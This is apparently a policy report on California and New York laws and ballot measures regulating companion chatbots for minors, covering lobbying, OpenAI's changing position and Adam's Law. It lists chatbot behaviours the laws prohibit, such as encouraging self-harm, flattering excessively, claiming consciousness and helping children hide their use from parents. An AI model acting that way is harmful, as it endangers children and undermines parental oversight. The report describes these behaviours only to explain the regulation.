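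In other respects the New York law is easier on companies. It has no "foreseeably capable" test and targets features that generate prohibited outputs during an interaction, so an operator has a stronger argument that the mere possibility of such an output is not a violation. Only the attorney general can sue under it, for up to $25,000 per violation plus damages and profits, and possibly for the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. An operator must check a user's age before providing any of the twelve features, and may not rely on the user's own claim to be an adult. The operator must offer more than one way to verify age, including one that either requires no government identification or keeps the user anonymous.

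Business groups called this bill a ban too. The Business Council, which represents New York employers, objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026) to an earlier draft that barred chatbots from saying "I" and let injured people sue for punitive damages. The final text does neither, but in July CCIA still asked Hochul to veto it. CCIA's *Veto Request on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026) calls the bill an "unworkable ban" that would effectively eliminate personalised AI tutoring and could push minors toward foreign services beyond the reach of American law. It proposes protecting only children under 13.

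Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum did not call the law a ban, but she shared some of the concern about vagueness. She told LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". James Steyer of Common Sense Media called the law the strongest of its kind in the country.

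From January, operators of general-purpose chatbots will have to either build a restricted version for New York's teenagers or turn them away. If the large companies keep serving them, Newsom's prediction will look considerably weaker, because New York covers more products and prohibits more behaviour than AB 1064 would have. If the companies turn teenagers away, it will be hard to tell whether the narrower California bill would have had the same effect.

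### Lobbying and the replies to the veto

In February 2026, Bauer-Kahan said the bill never reached the governor's desk because social media companies had spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session. The bill did reach the governor, who vetoed it, and Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) describes her figure as hard to verify. The newspaper did find that Google and Meta both listed AB 1064 among the bills they worked on and spent much more in the second half of 2025.

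CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) gives companies' spending totals for the whole year. *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge*, by the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigned for AB 1064, gives figures for trade groups in the first half of the year.

| Organisation | Period | State lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2025 | At least $4.6 million |
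| Google | 2025 | Over $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Over $155,000 |
| TechNet | January to June 2025 | About $200,000 |
| Chamber of Progress | January to June 2025 | About $200,000 |
| CCIA | January to June 2025 | $60,000 |

These sums cover all the bills each organisation worked on, so they do not show how much it spent against AB 1064. The trade groups' figures also stop before the final push in September. Meta spent more than in any year since it began lobbying in Sacramento in 2010, but Google had spent more in 2024, when it was fighting other bills. Meta also gave $1,245,000 to nonprofits at the request of California officials, including Newsom. Newsom's spokesman said such payments do not influence his decisions.

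Newsom adopted the coalition's conclusion and its phrase "effectively ban". That fits Bauer-Kahan's account, but he may also have found the argument persuasive. TechNet thanked him for protecting students' access to learning tools and "potentially life-saving medical treatments". The claim about medical treatments is hard to reconcile with the final bill, which dealt only with companion chatbots for children.

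One of AB 1064's supporters told Axios that she was open to talks with the administration about a bill that "strikes the right balance". Axios could not determine what changes would satisfy Newsom, and his office did not respond to its questions. Common Sense Media began preparing a ballot measure on the issue.

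## The ballot measures and the law signed in September 2026

On 22 October 2025, nine days after the veto, James Steyer of Common Sense Media filed a ballot measure called the California Kids AI Safety Act. MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* notes that he took much of its wording from AB 1064.

### Common Sense Media's measure

The measure defined a companion chatbot much as AB 1064 had. It would also have ended SB 243's exemptions for video games and smart speakers, according to *A.G. File No. 2025-025* (2025), a review by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the Legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser. Other parts covered any AI product intended for children, applied directly to them, or used to process their personal information. The measure defined a child as any California resident under 18.

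Like AB 1064, Steyer's measure would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot capable of listed kinds of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. It also restored much of what legislators had cut from AB 1064 during 2025. The California Department of Justice would have sorted AI products into four levels of risk, certified independent auditors and kept a public database. Products that collected children's biometric data or assessed their emotions would have been banned for minors, with a narrow medical exception for reading emotions.

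The state could have sought $25,000 for each violation, as under AB 1064, but families would have gained much more. A child who suffered actual harm could have recovered the greater of $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million, or three times the actual damages. With five violations and $2,000 in therapy bills, the child could have recovered $25,000, because tripling the bills gives only $6,000. Social media companies could also have owed these damages if they failed to take appropriate steps to avoid injuring minors.

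Schools would have had to stop pupils from using phones and other internet-enabled devices during school time by July 2027, with some exceptions. The Legislative Analyst's Office put the state's regulatory and enforcement costs at up to tens of millions of dollars a year, partly offset by fees and penalties. It also thought some companies might respond by restricting use by under-18s, as Newsom had predicted for AB 1064.

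### OpenAI's measure and the voiding clause

On 5 December 2025 Thomas Hiltachk, a Sacramento lawyer acting for OpenAI, filed a competing measure, the *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* (Hiltachk, 2025). It reproduces SB 243 almost word for word, so the two are the same on coverage, age, duties, violations and enforcement.

OpenAI's measure would have repeated rules already in SB 243 but made them harder to amend. The Legislature can amend SB 243 by a simple majority. Amending the measure would have required two-thirds of each house, and any change would have had to further the measure's purposes. Legislators who wanted stricter rules could have faced a lawsuit over whether their changes met that condition. CalMatters reported that critics called OpenAI's filing manipulative.

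If voters had approved both measures, a clause in OpenAI's text would have put the one with more yes votes into effect and voided the other. Ballotpedia (2025) found a similar clause in Common Sense Media's measure. Ordinarily, when Californians pass two measures at the same election, the more popular one prevails only where they conflict. OpenAI's clause treated any rival measure on the same subject as conflicting in its entirety. If OpenAI's measure had passed with 61% of the vote and Common Sense Media's with 58%, Common Sense Media's school phone ban would have been void along with its chatbot rules, even though OpenAI's text did not mention schools.

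The clause gave OpenAI a way to defeat the stricter measure without persuading a majority to vote against it. A parent who voted yes on both, hoping for the most protection, would have had no influence on which one took effect. Common Sense Media and OpenAI therefore both had good reason to negotiate, since either measure could have lost this way.

### The merged measure

The two organisations announced a joint proposal, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, on 9 January 2026. "We wrote this initiative to protect kids, and we welcome OpenAI's full support," Steyer said, according to SecurityBrief US. Formally, however, the proposal was an amendment to OpenAI's measure. Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) shows that Hiltachk filed the amendment the day before the announcement and remained the official proponent.

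The merged measure covered more chatbots than SB 243 or AB 1064. Its new duties applied to consumer AI products that mainly simulate human conversation, such as ChatGPT, whether or not they could meet a user's social needs. It exempted business tools, voice assistants and tools designed for a narrow topic.

Companies would have had to estimate each user's age range with technology built for that purpose, or rely on a signal from an app store or operating system. They could have overridden the result only if they actually knew it was wrong. If a company could not determine a user's age, it would have had to apply safeguards "appropriate to the risks", which would have left it some discretion.

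For products available to children, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* would have required companies to:

- assess risks to children every year and take reasonable steps to reduce them;
- maintain a crisis protocol and, by default, alert a parent with a linked account if a child appeared to be at material risk of severe harm;
- take reasonable measures against claims to be human, encouragement of exclusive emotional reliance and some romantic role-play;
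- give parents controls over memory, time limits and the use of their child's data for training; and
- pay for an independent audit each year and send the report to the attorney general.

The measure would have required companies to assess only the risk of "severe harm", which it defined as significant physical injury due to suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. A company would not have had to assess whether its chatbot left teenagers depressed or isolated unless physical injury might follow. Separate clauses addressed eating disorders and explicit sexual content, but the narrow definition could have weakened those too, because the measure did not require companies to go beyond what was reasonable given their documented risks.

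A company would have violated the measure if it failed to implement or maintain a required safeguard. Only the attorney general could have enforced the new duties, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct or materially false information. Families could still have sued under SB 243 over breaches of its original duties, such as a missing suicide protocol, but the measure would not have let them sue over breaches of the new ones, such as a missing time-limit control.

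Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)* correctly lists the proposal as an initiative statute. It would have changed the Business and Professions Code, not the state constitution. Some reports, including HSJ Chronicle's *OpenAI, childrens' advocates join forces on initiative to protect kids from chatbots*, wrongly described it as a constitutional amendment, and CalMatters gave the number of signatures needed for an amendment.

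### The critics and the end of the measure

LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reported that two advocacy groups, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, objected that the measure would shield technology companies from accountability. The enforcement provisions give that criticism some support. The basic penalty was one twenty-fifth of AB 1064's, and the measure dropped the large damages in Common Sense Media's own measure. The new duties could not have supported a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which plaintiffs often use against companies that break other laws. The measure preserved a child's right to seek damages under other state laws, but that clause protected only individual claims and expressly excluded class actions.

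Government Technology reported that the sponsors presented the measure as a response to parents' concerns and to what they had learned from AB 1064's failure. The measure would have given children protections that SB 243 lacks, including age estimation, audits and parental controls. The critics' charge is therefore too strong if the measure is compared with SB 243, but it is more persuasive if the comparison is with what Common Sense Media had proposed two months earlier.

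The state cleared the merged measure for signature gathering on 10 February 2026. Proponents who wanted officials to check a random sample of signatures had until about 17 April to submit their petitions. Common Sense Media and OpenAI abandoned the measure before it reached the ballot, and the dispute returned to the Legislature. A bill had a practical advantage for everyone involved because, as MultiState pointed out, legislators can amend it until shortly before the final vote, whereas proponents cannot revise an initiative once they start collecting signatures.

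### From the ballot to the Legislature

Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 1119 on 17 February, a week after the state cleared the merged measure. The bill at first contained only a statement of intent to legislate on chatbots and children's safety. Amendments on 25 March added risk assessments, audits and a right to sue. Assembly members Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had written AB 1064, and Buffy Wicks became co-authors, so the legislators behind the two competing bills of 2025 were now working on the same bill.

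They also used parts of the merged measure. The final bill's definitions of a child safety policy and of parental controls are nearly identical to the measure's, and its crisis protocol follows the same outline.

A parallel bill to SB 1119, AB 2023, started in the Assembly. Senate Judiciary Committee staff described the two as companion bills that would establish a framework to protect children and give parents better tools. AB 2023 passed the Assembly in May and cleared its last Senate committee by 6 votes to 1 on 13 August. LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026) records that the bill went to the inactive file on 30 August at Padilla's request. The next day the Assembly passed SB 1119 and the Senate approved the final version by 39 votes to 0.

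Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that the law was part of a set of bills on children's use of the internet.

### Which chatbots and users Adam's Law covers

Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot and its three exemptions. It also exempts colleges that provide a chatbot only for educational use, and employers that provide one only to their staff. In *Adam's Law*, a guide for the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots. Because it uses the same definition as SB 243, it is also unclear about when a general-purpose product becomes a companion chatbot, a problem the merged measure would have avoided.

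An operator must either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. It must first check the app store or operating system signal that AB 1043 requires. If there is no usable signal, such as when someone opens the chatbot in a browser, the operator must reasonably determine that the user is not a minor, as under California's 2024 law on social media feeds. Eichen and Leong explain that the attorney general's rules for that law will set the standard. The draft rules permit facial age estimation, identity documents and cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor, but a user's own statement of age is not enough.

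Few large operators are likely to treat everyone as a child, because they would then have to impose the children's time limits on each adult until they actually knew that person was an adult.

### What operators must do for children

The full text at CalMatters (2026) sets four default restrictions for children:

- The chatbot may not carry earlier conversations into later ones.
- It may not send push notifications.
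- A single session may last no more than one hour.
- Total daily use of the operator's companion chatbots may not exceed two hours.

Only a parent can change these settings. If no parent account is linked to the child's, the settings must stay as they are, so a 17-year-old whose parents never set up an account cannot get a third hour. The rule on memory is looser from age 16, when teenagers may resume stored conversations as long as the operator does not use them to build a lasting profile.

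These restrictions would affect the 15-year-old who uses a general-purpose chatbot for algebra more than anything in SB 243 would. By default, the chatbot could not use last week's conversation about fractions. However, the law's definition of conversational memory excludes information needed to "enable user preferences", including in educational settings. An operator might argue that a note to explain fractions slowly is such a preference. If a court disagreed, his parents could still switch the memory on.

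Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour. Several come from AB 1064, including encouraging self-harm, drug use or disordered eating, and discouraging a child from confiding in a suitable adult. Others are new, including expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and helping a child hide their use of it from parents.

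These provisions address much of the industry's case against AB 1064. An operator that takes sensible precautions can comply even if its chatbot sometimes fails, so a test that finds one bad reply in 100,000 does not by itself prove a violation. A clause on "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" replaces the one on validating a child's beliefs, and it would not prohibit a kind answer about Santa Claus. It will still be hard to judge how much praise for a child's drawing is excessive.

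The restriction on sexual material now covers text as well as images, unlike the one in SB 243. But it applies to "obscene matter" and sexual abuse material, and obscenity is a narrower legal category than the "erotic or sexually explicit" interactions in AB 1064. The clause on romantic interest would cover many sexual role-plays that are not obscene, though perhaps not a sexual story about other people.

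If an operator determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or both. It may not notify the parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child. If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. Those records could be important evidence for families like the Raines.

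Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess the risk of physical, financial and severe psychological harm to children, as well as privacy intrusions and unlawful discrimination. These risks cover much more than the merged measure's "severe harm". Independent audits begin by 1 January 2029 and recur every two years, but operators with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption could spare many specialised companion companies while leaving the largest makers of general-purpose chatbots subject to audits.

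### Penalties, lawsuits and a six-month gap

An operator violates Adam's Law if it fails in any duty the law imposes, whether or not a child is harmed. The attorney general and local prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Including local prosecutors matters because the state had expected to enforce AB 1064 with only one additional lawyer. If an operator negligently left the time limits off for 10,000 children, and a court treated that as one violation per child, the maximum penalty would be $50 million.

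A child who suffers actual harm can sue for actual damages, legal fees and a court order. Emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. The teenager who chatted for seven hours would have a clearer case than under SB 243, because the operator should have stopped her after one hour. But she would no longer have a $1,000 minimum award, and losing a night's sleep would probably not be serious enough.

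Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties to known minors on 1 January 2027, but its new protections for children do not begin until 1 July. For those six months, neither law will require break reminders or measures against sexually explicit material for minors. SB 243's suicide protocol and general disclosure rule will remain in force. Operators must start determining ages in January, although one that treats everyone as a child could argue that it has no additional protections to apply until July.

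### OpenAI's change of position

In 2025 OpenAI argued that separate state laws would confuse AI companies and burden them with compliance costs. Chris Lehane, one of its senior policy executives, wrote favourably about proposals in Congress for a moratorium on such laws. Greg Brockman, the company's president, personally gave tens of millions of dollars to a political fund that opposed the state laws.

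A year later, OpenAI helped shape Adam's Law and endorsed it. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Ann O'Leary, another policy executive, worked with the bill's three authors in sometimes tense talks. OpenAI described its role as educating legislators. It told them that ChatGPT, unlike social media, has no endless scroll, and that most teenagers use it for specific projects. O'Leary said she expected the law to set the standard for young people's safety with AI.

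The shift had begun by January, when OpenAI backed the merged measure. That measure would have exposed the company to smaller penalties than Adam's Law and to no new private lawsuits, so OpenAI eventually accepted more than it had first offered. It also avoided some of the provisions it had most reason to fear, which appeared in successive versions of SB 1119 but did not survive: punitive damages, a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, and an annual public report on audits by the attorney general. Forlini's source would not disclose which points were most contentious, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved", so the cuts cannot be attributed to OpenAI.

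Forlini also reported that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill because it does not allow users under 18. The final text only partly exempts operators that exclude minors. They avoid the requirements for default settings, risk assessments and audits, but must still determine users' ages and publish how they do so. The partial exemption still gives companies a legal incentive to turn teenagers away, which Newsom had said he wanted to avoid. The incentive is weaker than under AB 1064, because an operator that admits children can realistically complete the steps the new law requires.

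| Question | AB 1064 (vetoed 2025) | Merged measure (abandoned 2026) | Adam's Law (signed 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which chatbots? | Generative AI combining personalised memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue | Most consumer AI products that mainly simulate conversation | AI capable of meeting a user's social needs, as in SB 243 |
| Who is a minor? | Until 2027, a user the operator actually knows is a child; afterwards, anyone not reasonably determined to be an adult | A user whose estimated age is under 18, unless the company knows otherwise; safeguards where age is unknown | Operator must determine age or treat everyone as a child |
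| What must the company do? | Keep children away from chatbots foreseeably capable of six harmful behaviours | Assess risks of severe physical injury, offer parental controls, undergo yearly audits | Limit time and memory by default, take reasonable measures against 14 behaviours, assess risks, undergo audits every two years |
| What is a violation? | Offering a child such a chatbot, even if no harm follows | Failing to implement or maintain a safeguard | Failing to carry out a listed duty |
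| Who enforces it, and for how much? | Attorney general: $25,000 per violation; harmed child: actual and punitive damages | Attorney general only for new duties: up to $1,000, or $10,000 if wilful; SB 243's right to sue kept for its original duties | Public prosecutors: up to $5,000 per child, or $15,000 if intentional, for each violation; harmed child: actual damages |
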